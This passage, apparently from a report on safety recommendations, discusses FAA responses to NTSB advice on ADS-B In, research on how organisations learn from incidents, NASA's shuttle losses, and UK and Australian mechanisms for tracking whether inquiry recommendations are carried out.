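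- **Helicopter routes:** the FAA would have to review published routes nationwide and report to Congress on whether they are safe.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. As of December 7, neither chamber had voted on the final text. Leaders expected to attach it to a year-end package, possibly the government funding bill. If the text becomes law, the deadline for ADS-B In will fall nearly seven years after the collision and 23 years after the NTSB's 2008 request.

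### When is a refusal right?

Some refusals are a sign that the board and the regulator are both doing their jobs. A board can recommend whatever would make people safer, but a regulator has to consider whether the proposal is feasible, what it would cost and what else the same money and staff could do. A regulator that adopted every recommendation would sometimes spend a large sum to prevent one death when the same sum could have prevented ten elsewhere. A board could also reach 100 percent adoption by recommending only what recipients were already willing to do.

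This makes a count of refusals hard to interpret. In February 2009 Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The NTSB made 25 new recommendations to the FAA. Homendy told senators in 2026 that the board had rated the FAA's response unacceptable on 11 of them, ten closed and one still open. That is a lot after such a serious accident, but whether the FAA was wrong in each case depends on what the recommendation would have cost and achieved.

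For ADS-B In, the FAA's objection about feasibility was reasonable at first. In 1969 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop a system as well as install it, so engineering work explains part of the delay over the next two decades. In 2008 even ADS-B Out was not yet compulsory, and in 2011 the advisory committee still wanted more testing of ADS-B In. But by the time of the Ketchikan correspondence, the FAA was encouraging operators to install ADS-B In voluntarily, which implies that suitable equipment existed.

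Cost is harder to judge. Homendy told senators that since 2008 the board had investigated 211 midair collisions and losses of safe separation, in which 281 people died. The board had raised concerns about see and avoid in almost half of these cases. Suppose that ADS-B In would have prevented half of the deaths, and that preventing a death is worth $13 million, an illustrative figure in the range US agencies use. Averaged over about 18 years, the benefit would be 281 × ½ × $13 million ÷ 18, or roughly $100 million a year, not counting injuries and wrecked aircraft.

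Without the Washington collision, the total is 214 deaths over 17 years, and the benefit is about $80 million a year. The case for ADS-B In was therefore nearly as strong before the collision as after it.

Homendy said a receiver for a small aircraft costs a few hundred dollars if the pilot already has a headset and a phone or tablet. At $500 each, one year's benefit of $100 million would pay for 200,000 receivers. A built-in system for an airliner would cost much more, but Homendy gave no figure for it. The assumption that ADS-B In would prevent half of the deaths may also be too optimistic, since some of these accidents probably happened outside the airspace where the rule would apply. The calculation supports requiring at least cheap receivers in small aircraft, but it doesn't show whether every airliner should have a built-in system.

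However, the FAA didn't make this case in its replies about Ketchikan. It first said that a rule would take years, and later that its existing requirements were adequate. The time needed explains why a rule would come late, but it is also a reason to start early. The existing requirements could have been adequate if the FAA had been controlling the risk in other ways, such as keeping helicopters away from landing aircraft. That might have been cheaper than equipping every aircraft, and near Washington it would have dealt with the hazard more directly. But the agency had not acted on warnings about helicopter traffic there and could not show that it had reviewed the route.

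The Ketchikan recommendation covered only charter and commuter aircraft, so accepting it would probably not have prevented the Washington collision. A civil rule based on the broader 2008 request could have given the airline crew the 59-second warning, though it would not necessarily have applied to the Army's helicopters.

The general defence of refusals therefore still holds after the midair case, but the FAA was wrong to rely on it after Ketchikan. A regulator may decide that a recommendation costs too much or that another measure would work better, but it has to make the comparison and then carry out the alternative. The Pentagon's objection to ROTOR had a similar weakness. Hiding the position of a secret mission can be worth some risk to other aircraft, but that doesn't justify hiding a training flight beside a busy airport.

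## Where does learning stall inside an organisation?

An organisation can accept every recommendation it receives and still learn little from its incidents. Most incidents never reach an investigation board, so the organisation's own staff have to notice them, find the causes, choose a fix, carry it out and check that it worked. Learning can stall at any of these steps.

### Eleven steps from report to check

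Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided this process into 11 steps in four stages. They based the steps on earlier research, expert opinion and the systems of large companies, mostly in oil and petrochemicals. They emailed a survey to the 2,200 members of a Dutch society of safety professionals and asked contacts in seven sectors to pass it on. Of the 649 replies, they analysed 303 complete ones from people in those sectors, which included chemicals, construction, metal and transport.

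For each step, respondents said whether their organisation had formal arrangements, such as a procedure or a division of tasks, and how well the step worked in practice.

| Stage | Steps | Formally organised | Done well in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating | Report the incident, register it, decide how deeply to investigate, gather facts, analyse them | 85% | 65% |
| Planning | Recommend measures, set priorities, write an action plan | 70% | 60% |
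| Intervening | Communicate the plan, find the resources to carry it out | 59% | 51% |
| Evaluating | Check the actions and their effects | 53% | 38% |

Respondents also named the worst bottleneck in their organisation. The most common answers were evaluation, at 20 percent, and reporting, at 19 percent. An even split across the 11 steps would have given each 9 percent.

The result for reporting is surprising, because 98 percent of respondents said their organisation had formal arrangements for it, and they rated it above almost every other step. But an organisation can't learn from incidents that go unreported, so even a modest weakness in reporting limits what it can learn. Safety staff also can't see how many incidents go unreported, so their rating of this step is the least reliable.

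Evaluation was weak in all seven sectors. Respondents said that when their organisations did evaluate a fix, they often checked only that someone had carried it out, not whether it prevented a recurrence. The CSB's surveys of closed recommendations had the same limitation.

Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied the four percentages in the last column, which gives just under 8 percent, and concluded that organisations use less than 10 percent of their "learning potential". It is hard to say what this number measures, because each percentage is the share of respondents who thought a stage went well, not the share of lessons that got through it. The product is the share of organisations that do all four stages well only if being good at one stage is unrelated to being good at another. Performance across the stages seems related, since a single underlying factor explained 70 percent of the variation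 in the survey's performance ratings. The true share could be as high as 38 percent. The ranking of the stages is therefore more informative than the 10 percent figure, although safety professionals often run the investigations themselves and may have rated that stage generously.

The researchers also studied documents and interviewed staff at three of the larger companies. People were mostly willing to act, but planned actions got lost among the many others from incident analyses and audits. Few companies kept an overview or set priorities, so what got done depended on the time and money available. This favoured quick fixes over work on underlying causes. The researchers found no case where anyone had checked whether a fix prevented further incidents.

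### Near misses that look like successes

Before anyone can report a near miss, someone has to see it as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that people tend to see it as a success instead. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose space mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and clearly above the one whose mission failed, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

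In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on how often equipment failed, but gave only some of them a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it felt safer and were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Some reassurance after a lucky escape is rational. Suppose engineers think a fault is equally likely to destroy 1 percent of flights or 10 percent. After nine safe flights, the probability that the higher figure is right has fallen from 50 percent to

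0.9⁹ ÷ (0.9⁹ + 0.99⁹) ≈ 30 percent.

The safe flights are real evidence, but a 30 percent chance of a one-in-ten risk is a poor reason to stop worrying. According to Dillon and Tinsley, the participants made a different mistake by feeling safer without having revised their estimate of the odds.

These were individuals making decisions about imaginary missions. A company can correct for such a bias by collecting near misses and analysing them together, and airlines apparently do. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they learned from a near miss only if it fit a recognised category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). Airlines may therefore be missing warnings about hazards that have not yet caused an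 accident, where a near miss could teach them most.

### Problems that staff solve too well

Staff may also deal with a problem so efficiently that nobody else hears about it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. It reports 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication, and 166 were problems that got in the way of a task, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or incomplete information.

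In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. In the other 7 percent, the nurse also drew someone's attention to the problem. This was a lenient count that included any behaviour that could have started an inquiry into the cause.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but the other unit now had less linen, and the people who supplied it did not learn that they had sent too little. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to such failures.

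Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually consider strengths, rather than lazy nurses or difficult problems. Hospitals value staff who take personal responsibility for solving problems, they schedule nurses so tightly that they have time only for patients, and they let units run without a manager close by. Most of the nurses they interviewed believed that their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Nurses also stopped raising problems because speaking up had not worked. One said, "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

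The 93 percent figure may overstate how much goes unreported. A nurse who runs out of linen ten times needs to report it only once, and the observers would have missed a complaint made at a meeting the following week. But the researchers had chosen eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse. The researchers also noticed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit. A reporting form would not put managers there, and it would take up more of the nurse's time.

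### Correcting an error or questioning an assumption

An organisation can report an incident, investigate it and fix the cause, yet leave a more important mistake in its assumptions uncorrected. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön used the term single-loop learning for cases where people correct an error but keep the assumptions and values that guided them. In double-loop learning, people also examine those assumptions and change them if necessary.

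The Space Shuttle, for example, took off attached to a large external fuel tank covered in insulating foam, and pieces of foam often broke off during the climb. Some came from the bipod ramps, wedges of foam where struts joined the tank to the crew-carrying orbiter. In the early 1990s, NASA traced several of these losses to flaws in a nearby layer of foam, and after a flight in June 1992 it changed how workers sprayed the area. The change seemed to solve the problem for ten years, according to the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which NASA had appointed to assess its work on the shuttle.

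This was single-loop learning. Foam was coming off, so NASA tried to make it stick better. People throughout NASA continued to believe that the airflow would carry loose foam around the front of the wing, and that foam was too light to break the panels there. The Return to Flight Task Group later identified both beliefs as wrong. Double-loop learning would have meant testing them, for example by firing foam at a panel. If the panels had broken, NASA would have had reason to treat every loss of foam as a threat to the crew rather than a maintenance problem.

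In January 2003 a piece of foam from the left bipod ramp hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. On February 1 hot air entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. NASA thoroughly tested how much of an impact the wing panels could withstand only after the accident.

Double-loop learning is a useful idea, but it is hard to test. NASA relied on many assumptions, most of them presumably correct, and anyone who starts from a disaster can find one that was wrong. Saying that an organisation failed at double-loop learning may then mean little more than that it had an accident. Researchers also use the term in different ways. Drupsteen and colleagues count checking whether a fix worked as double-loop learning, though a company could do this without changing any of its assumptions. They also say they "assume" that dealing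 with underlying causes requires double-loop learning, so their case studies can't confirm that it does.

A fairer test would start before the accident. An organisation could write down which assumptions a safety decision depends on and which observations would contradict them. Outsiders could then check whether it changed its mind when those observations came in.

### How damage came to seem normal

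NASA had lost a shuttle before, when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing seven people. Rubber seals called O-rings, which were supposed to close a joint in one of the two booster rockets, had let hot gas escape. Engineers had already found gas damage to O-rings on boosters recovered from earlier flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept erosion of the space shuttle's seals. Engineers found an eroded seal and formally recorded it as a possible danger. They analysed it, made a repair or concluded that enough of the seal remained, and officially accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. The next time they found erosion, they compared it with the damage they had accepted before, rather than with the original design. Each step was small, but over several years they came to accept damage that would have alarmed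 them at the start. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

This account differs from the popular one, in which managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. According to Astronomy, NASA's staff followed every prescribed procedure. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers warned about the cold weather before the launch but lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. If Vaughan is right, following the rules more strictly would not have saved Challenger, because the rules allowed the standard to change.

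After the loss of Columbia, investigators found a similar history with the foam. It had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and off the left bipod ramp on nearly 10 percent of the 72 missions where the ramp was visible. The ramp lost foam again in October 2002, two shuttle flights before Columbia's last. NASA began to consider a new design but kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that people throughout the organisation had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". It also concluded that NASA had returned to practices from the time of Challenger by the eve of the accident.

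*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's conclusion is not independent support for Vaughan's theory. Selection is also a problem, because every organisation that operates complicated machines accepts some unexpected damage, usually without a disaster, and nobody has counted how often this was reasonable. The foam case is still convincing because NASA had no good evidence that the panels could survive a hit and relied on the fact that earlier hits had not destroyed a shuttle.

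### Twelve recommendations out of fifteen

The Columbia board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group judged that NASA had met 12 and missed three:

- **Stop the tank shedding debris.** NASA removed the bipod ramps and added heaters to prevent ice, but the tank could still shed pieces large enough to cripple an orbiter.
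- **Make the orbiter more resistant to impacts.** NASA made some improvements, but dropped its long-term plan after the president decided to retire the shuttle by 2010.
- **Develop a way to repair damage in orbit.** The techniques were not ready for an emergency. The group reached this verdict only by a slim margin.

NASA had worked hard on the three recommendations it did not fully meet, and the group thought full compliance might have been impossible. But those three dealt most directly with how Columbia was lost. Many of the 12 that NASA did meet concerned cameras, inspections, record-keeping and management. These were useful, but the score of 80 percent was a poor measure of how much danger remained, and the group itself warned against using its verdicts to estimate the safety of the next flight.

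One of the 12 recommendations called for a detailed plan for reorganising safety oversight, and NASA met it by having a mature plan. The group had a mixed view of the actual changes and noted continuing opposition inside NASA to a new technical authority that would be independent of the shuttle programme's managers. The board had predicted that its changes would be "internally resisted". Culture was a major theme of the board's report, but the group did not treat it as a condition for flying again, partly because the board had made no specific recommendation about it.

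Seven members of the group added their own, harsher observations to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They wrote that NASA had turned some mandatory requirements into "goals" when they proved difficult, which signalled to staff "that nothing is mandatory". Although they wanted firmer requirements, they also criticised NASA for promising to carry out all the recommendations before its engineers had analysed them. The board had not compared its proposals with the shuttle's other risks, and the members thought some of the money might have improved safety more if spent on those.

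NASA had meanwhile kept another pair of foam ramps, which protected cables and pipes on the tank from the airflow. It rebuilt part of one but did not change the design, because the ramps had a satisfactory flight history and no known foam loss since a change early in the programme. The same kind of reasoning had failed with the bipod ramps. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece came off one of the ramps NASA had kept.

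The foam missed the orbiter, but this time NASA treated the near miss as a failure. BTW Media reports that NASA grounded the fleet again and redesigned the tank before the next mission. NASA's changed response to the same kind of event is better evidence of learning than the 12 recommendations.

The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without another fatal accident. Like the years without a second Piper Alpha, this is weak evidence by itself that safety improved. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about two in three.

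### Do rocket makers learn from failure, and how soon do they forget?

Space launches also provide some of the best-known statistical evidence that organisations learn. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, but success did not bring similar gains.

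The study also estimated how quickly the lessons fade, by giving older launches less weight in the model. After a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. A possible reason is that people investigate failures and write down the causes, but don't do the same for successes. If organisations kept losing the lessons from failures at that rate, they would have 56 percent left after five years and 31 percent after ten.

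*Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022), a later study of launches up to 2017, found that organisations generally learn more when they launch in quick succession, but that a slower pace helps after a recent failure. This fits what NASA staff told the seven task group members. The staff said they had skipped some technical work because the next launch always seemed close, and that they would have planned differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for two years.

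There is a serious objection to the method behind much of this research. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, name Madsen and Desai's 2010 study among those that use some version of the following model:

chance of failure now = a + b × (successes so far) + c × (failures so far)

Researchers interpret a negative *c* as learning, because each past failure then seems to make the next one less likely. To test the model, Bennett and Snyder generated random data in which every attempt had a 1 percent chance of failing, whatever had happened before, so the data contained no learning. In their main example, each past failure still appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is more than the entire 1 percent risk. Over 1,000 random datasets, the model produced statistically significant results close to half the time, while a sound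 test would do so about 5 percent of the time.

One cause is the way the data are arranged. The attempts after the second failure and up to the third, for example, are by definition a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The next group begins with another run of successes, just after the count of past failures has gone up by one, so in the model the extra failure appears to cause the improvement. The other cause is that running totals drift in a way that makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

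Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which differ from this simple model in ways that may reduce the problem, and they did not rerun the rocket data. But the 89 and 34 percent estimates of how fast lessons fade come from an extended version of the same kind of model, so they need the same caution.

They then looked only at the most recent attempts, a method that had passed their test on random data. They applied it to more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. About 1 percent of the patients died within a day. After such a death, the transplant centre's next patient was slightly more likely to die within a day, with a risk of nearly 2 percent, although the estimate is imprecise. If centres learned quickly from these deaths, the next patient should have been safer. Deaths further back, up to ten operations earlier, generally made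 no difference.

This contradicts the idea that organisations automatically learn from failure, and it agrees with what Tucker and Edmondson saw on the wards. It doesn't rule out slower learning. Useful changes can take months, and this test would miss the learning at a centre that redesigned its procedures over the following year. A liver transplant may also fail for reasons the surgeons can't learn from.

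## What makes a recommendation more likely to be carried out?

Lawmakers can require recipients to respond to a recommendation, publish the recipients' promises, question them in public or send inspectors to check the work. They can also provide money or turn the recommendation into a binding rule. It is hard to tell how much any of these measures helps, because nobody chooses at random which recommendations get which measures.

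Recipients tend to carry out easy recommendations quickly, with or without pressure, while legislators and boards concentrate on the ones recipients resist. Suppose recipients carry out 90 percent of easy recommendations and 30 percent of hard ones, and public hearings make no difference. If a legislature holds hearings on 100 recommendations, 80 of them hard, recipients will carry out 0.3 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 42. Of another 100 that get no hearing, 20 of them hard, they will carry out 0.3 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 78. Hearings would then seem to make recommendations less likely to be carried out. Funding, by contrast, can look more effective than it is, because governments tend to fund what they already want to do.

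The grades below allow for this. A grade of "strong" would require a comparison of similar recommendations with and without the measure, and no measure has one. "Moderate" means several cases in which the measure visibly changed what a recipient did, or a comparison with obvious flaws. "Weak" means a single case or a plausible argument.

| Measure | Evidence that it helps | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
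| Duty to respond | Moderate for replies, weak for action | Reply rates in two English systems |
| Public tracking | Weak | New British records, and an American list with mixed results |
| Independent monitor | Weak but promising | One Australian state |
| A body that outlives its report | Moderate | American boards that kept asking until a regulator acted |
| Pressure from the legislature | Moderate for binding orders, weak for hearings | Acts of Congress, and a few British committee inquiries |
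| Earmarked money | Weak | One well-funded hospital programme |
| Binding rules and standards | Moderate for making a change last | The CSB's checks on closed recommendations |

### Getting a reply

Recipients of coroners' reports and of HSSIB's recommendations both have a legal duty to respond. Only 58 percent of coroners' reports have a full set of published replies. HSSIB's chair, Baker (2026), writes in *Building a safer future for patients* that HSSIB has had replies to all 56 recommendations it has made since April 2024.

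The difference is probably partly because HSSIB follows up every recommendation on a schedule, while coroners have no role after the inquest. But HSSIB also has far fewer recommendations to follow, and it sends most of them to national bodies with staff to handle such letters. Recipients have been slower to act. By Baker's count, they had completed 11 of the 56 recommendations by August 2026 and were still working on the other 45. Most of those 45 are too recent to count as failures.

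A duty to respond to recommendations can be useful even when a public body rejects them. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024) that the government had good reason not to carry out some of the Shipman inquiry's recommendations, because they would have had unintended consequences. She wanted public bodies to be required to say whether they accept a recommendation and, if not, why.

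A quick reply can also be careless. After the Grenfell inquiry's first report in 2019, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, accepted in principle everything it had asked of central government, including personal evacuation plans for disabled residents of tall buildings. The Home Office later decided that the plans would be too costly and impractical. In 2023 it won a court case over whether the government had made a binding promise. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* (2025), by a barrister who represented the Home Office in that case, suggests that inquiries should hear the government's objections before they settle their recommendations. Air accident investigators already do something similar when they send recipients a draft.

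### Who decides that the work is complete?

Until 2025, no single source showed what the British government had done about public inquiry recommendations. The UK Government's *Public Inquiries: Recommendations and the Government Response* (2025) went online that July, covering the inquiries into Grenfell Tower and into infected blood given to patients. In March 2026 the government added the Post Office and Fuller inquiries. The UK Government's *Fuller Inquiry Recommendations Dashboard* (2026) lets readers sort recommendations by the government's response and by progress. The Welsh Government (2026) has since started its own record.

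The British record covers only inquiry recommendations made since 2024, so most of the thousands made since 1990 remain untracked. In March 2025, a minister told Parliament that the government would consider making the record a lasting legal requirement. Without that requirement, a later government could stop updating the record.

The government also decides for itself which recommendations to mark as complete. In 2026, two members of the panel that had investigated child sexual abuse wrote to the home secretary about their recommendation that certain people should have to report abuse. They said the government had weakened the proposed duty until it was ineffective, according to an MP quoted in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The government said it had implemented the recommendation in full. A public record helps outsiders notice such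 disputes but can't resolve them.

From 1990 to 2023, the NTSB published a Most Wanted List, a short list of the safety improvements it considered most important. The last edition called for both safety management systems and flight data recorders at charter operators. The FAA later required the management systems but was still resisting the recorders in early 2025. Both recommendations had the same publicity and went to the same agency, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the cost of fitting recorders to older aircraft.

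The NTSB dropped the list so that it could advocate on new issues as they arose. That decision isn't evidence of whether the list worked. Comparing listed and unlisted recommendations wouldn't settle the question either, because the board had reason to list the ones that weren't making progress.

### "Show me": the monitor in Victoria

In 2009, bushfires killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria. The royal commission that investigated them, a type of public inquiry, recommended an independent monitor to check whether its other recommendations were carried out. The state parliament created the post by law, and Neil Comrie held it for four years.

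Comrie described to the Statutory Inquiries Committee how such a system should work:

1. The government formally accepts the recommendations, so that officials know it wants them carried out.
2. Each department splits its recommendations into separate actions, because one recommendation may contain three or four. It names the person responsible for each action and sets a deadline.
3. The government approves and publishes the plan, including its reasons for anything it won't do.
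4. The monitor checks progress and reports to parliament at least once a year.

The department chooses its own deadlines, so it can't easily complain later that they were unrealistic. Some deadlines had to be long. For example, the commission wanted 12 power lines put underground, which took years.

Comrie also refused to rely on written assurances. When one agency reported that its new incident control centres were equipped and ready for the next fire, he sent staff to inspect one, and they found the equipment there but not installed. He reported this to the committee that oversaw the agency's work, and says the agency's attitude changed dramatically once people realised somebody was checking. If an agency was falling behind, he warned it before criticising it in public, to give it a chance to catch up.

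This is the clearest account of how follow-up can change behaviour, but it comes from the monitor himself, and nobody has compared Victoria with a similar state that had no monitor. The government had also accepted the recommendations after a disaster that killed 173 people, so it was under unusual pressure to act. Comrie credits the commission with a large fall in bushfire deaths, because the authorities stopped leaving residents to decide whether to stay and defend their homes. The change may well have saved lives, but most years would have fewer deaths than 2009 anyway. The control centre is more convincing evidence, because the monitor found a specific false report and could see what happened next.

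Lord Norton, who chaired the Lords committee, told MPs in 2026 that monitors in Australia had found that "absolutely nothing had happened" after a government claimed to have acted. If he meant the control centre, he overstated the failure, because the agency had bought the equipment but not finished the work.

Comrie's team had four people, including an office manager, so a monitor costs little compared with an inquiry. But Britain has many inquiries running at once, and Norris asked whether each would get a monitor and, if not, who would choose which ones did. Lord Hendy, a committee member, pointed out that Grenfell alone would need someone who understood fire brigades, construction materials and building regulations.

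### Auditors as monitors

A government can also give the job to an existing auditor. The Northern Ireland Audit Office agreed to track the recommendations of an inquiry into the Renewable Heat Incentive, a costly subsidy scheme. Norris said its task was easier than usual because 42 of the 44 recommendations went to the Northern Ireland Executive. Recommendations from a typical disaster inquiry go to a much wider mix of recipients.

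The US Government Accountability Office has no power to enforce its recommendations, but it gets agencies to carry out most of them. It publishes the status of each recommendation, writes to agency heads about the most important ones, and reports to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets. Each year it calculates what share of its recommendations from four years earlier have been carried out, and in recent years that share has been between 70 and 80 percent.

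The GAO's rate counts recommendations that are still open as not implemented, so the nearest NTSB equivalent is the much lower 43 percent for aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019. But the GAO often asks an agency to improve its own plans, data or procedures, while the NTSB often asks for a regulation that an entire industry may oppose. The GAO's rate therefore shows that agencies will act on a lot of advice they could legally ignore, but not how much of this is due to the follow-up.

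### Boards that outlast their reports

A public inquiry can make a recommendation only once, but a standing board can repeat it after the next accident and is still there to judge the result. The NTSB repeated its call for safety management systems seven times.

Some inquiry chairs have tried to follow up anyway. While the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing was still running, its chair held sessions at which recipients of its recommendations had to report on their progress. INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, asked the chair of the Grenfell inquiry to do the same for the recommendations in his first report, but he replied that he had no power to. Both inquiries worked under the same Act, so the chairs seem to have interpreted it differently, as INQUEST's director, Deborah Coles, told the Statutory Inquiries Committee.

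If an inquiry's chair is a serving judge, pressing ministers to carry out the recommendations might also compromise the judge's independence in later cases. For this reason, Sir Brian Leveson, who led the inquiry into the press, refused to answer a parliamentary committee's questions about how the government should implement his recommendations.

The Covid inquiry relies on interim reports and letters. According to 5 Essex Chambers, the chair asks each recipient to publish its plans within six months. The inquiry then writes to any that have not done so. After nine months it says it is disappointed, and after 12 it asks for reasons. This process works only while the inquiry exists.

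Sir Bernard Jenkin, an MP who had pressed for a healthcare investigation board, cited the railways in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* (2026). An inquiry into the 1999 Paddington rail crash led to a permanent Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Since then, he said, rail safety has improved and no rail crash has needed another public inquiry. The branch probably deserves some credit, but the railway also made other safety changes in that period. The lack of further inquiries mainly suggests that people trust the branch, not that recipients carry out its recommendations.

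We can't compare the two types of body directly because we don't have an overall success rate for inquiries. The case for permanent bodies rests on the NTSB's persistence with individual recommendations. This is good evidence that persistence can work, but we can learn little from it about how often it does.

### Pressure from the legislature

Besides asking questions, legislators can order a regulator to act, as Congress did with collision warning systems for airliners. The effect of such an order is fairly easy to trace.

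Hearings are weaker and depend on committee members having time to prepare. Norris told the Statutory Inquiries Committee that the Commons health committee had looked closely at what happened after the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, but that most select committees lack the staff to monitor a long list of recommendations. Her model was the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. The National Audit Office does the detailed work, and members then question the officials responsible. A monitoring body could do that detailed work for inquiries and send a committee only the cases that had gone wrong.

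In September 2024, the Lords committee called for a new Public Inquiries Committee, preferably drawn from both Houses, to monitor accepted recommendations from inquiries and major inquests. The new committee would publish a progress tracker, question ministers, and look for recommendations repeated across inquiries. The Lords also revived a 2014 proposal that the government should reply to each inquiry within three months, publish a plan, and report on it every year.

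The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) left the decision on the new committee to Parliament. It only partly accepted the three-month deadline, because costing a policy and getting departments to agree can take longer. It noted that an earlier government had thought six months more realistic. The Lords had repeated 26 of their 2014 recommendations, one in modified form. Of these, the government accepted nine, partly accepted one, said it had already implemented two, refused six and was still considering eight.

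Much of what it accepted depended on new guidance it promised to publish. In March 2026, 13 months later, a minister said in a parliamentary answer that the handbook for people running inquiries would appear "in due course".

The Lords committee had reason to doubt that accepted recommendations would be carried out. 5 Essex Chambers reports that only one of the 33 recommendations the committee made in 2014 had visibly led to action by 2024. That recommendation was to create a central unit to pass on experience between inquiries, and one of the committee's own expert witnesses had not heard of the unit. If Warwick is also right that the government carried out none of the 19 recommendations it had accepted, then the government had not accepted the recommendation to create the unit.

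Parliament has not created the new committee. A Lords committee responsible for such decisions pointed to the cost in July 2025, and Lord Norton told MPs that he was disappointed but not surprised by this. Winson reports in *Select committee to scrutinise public inquiries and implementation of their findings* that the existing Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has taken up the work instead, as the Infected Blood Inquiry recommended. It held four evidence sessions between June and November 2026.

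Norton thinks monitoring has a deterrent effect because ministers know somebody is checking. He would still prefer a dedicated committee, which could build a memory of past inquiries and would be easier for victims to find. The existing committee's chair, Simon Hoare, replied that getting the job done mattered more than "badges and labels". Hoare is right that a name won't get a recommendation carried out, but a committee with many other duties may stop checking when something more urgent comes up.

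### A register for healthcare

The health service has been moving slowly towards its own system. HSSIB recommended that the health department create a national mechanism to track recommendations from inquiries, investigations and coroners until recipients had carried them out. The department replied in May 2025 that it would design one by that autumn, according to HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings*.

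In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash proposed that the National Quality Board, which brings together the main health bodies and regulators, should keep a collection of recommendations, decide which mattered most, and monitor what happened to them (HTN, *DHSC patient safety review outlines nine recommendations*, 2025). A year later, NHS England's *Quality in the NHS* said the system was still to be built. The board would set up its governance and test ways of tracking, costing and ranking recommendations during the 2026/27 financial year.

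The plan addresses two of the complaints that hospitals made to HSSIB, that there are too many recommendations and that few include an estimate of cost. It also gives recipients a good deal of power, because the board includes bodies that receive many of the recommendations and it answers to the health secretary. Recipients know best what is feasible, but they may also be tempted to give expensive recommendations about their own work a low priority. Publishing the reasons for each ranking would make that easier to spot.

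### Money and binding rules

All of England's acute hospital trusts are now introducing Martha's Rule, the scheme for urgent second opinions. NHS England says it led to about 400 potentially life-saving transfers to more intensive care in its first year. Few recommendations spread so fast, but we can't separate the effect of its funding from the effects of its political support and the appeal of the idea. Funding is at least necessary, since hospitals can't carry out what they can't pay for.

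Binding rules are hard to obtain, as OSHA's unfinished standard for combustible dust shows, but once a regulator or industry body has adopted one, it tends to last. In the CSB's latest check, all 46 regulations, guides and standards were still in force, compared with 15 of the 18 other changes that recipients reported on. A rule also reaches companies that never received the recommendation, though some may ignore it.

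In one case, HSSIB checked whether a new standard reached patients. After HSSIB investigated jaundice in newborn babies, the national body that writes clinical guidance changed its advice. According to Baker, HSSIB then found that one hospital trust had introduced an automatic laboratory process, which had picked up abnormal results in 72 babies before any clinician had asked for a jaundice test. The process is a strong action because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering to order the test. Results from one trust don't show how widely hospitals adopted the process, but they are much better evidence than a letter saying that the guidance has changed.

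Another of HSSIB's successes is harder to assess. Its predecessor investigated a death from aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, and helped bring about the first joint national guidance on diagnosing it. Emergency operations on the aorta rose by 82 percent over ten years, which meant more than 300 extra patients a year. Jenkin told MPs that the report "led to" those 300 treatments, while Baker shares the credit with doctors, professional bodies and patient campaigners. The predecessor began work only in 2017, so some of the increase may well have come before its report.

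### Weakening the boards

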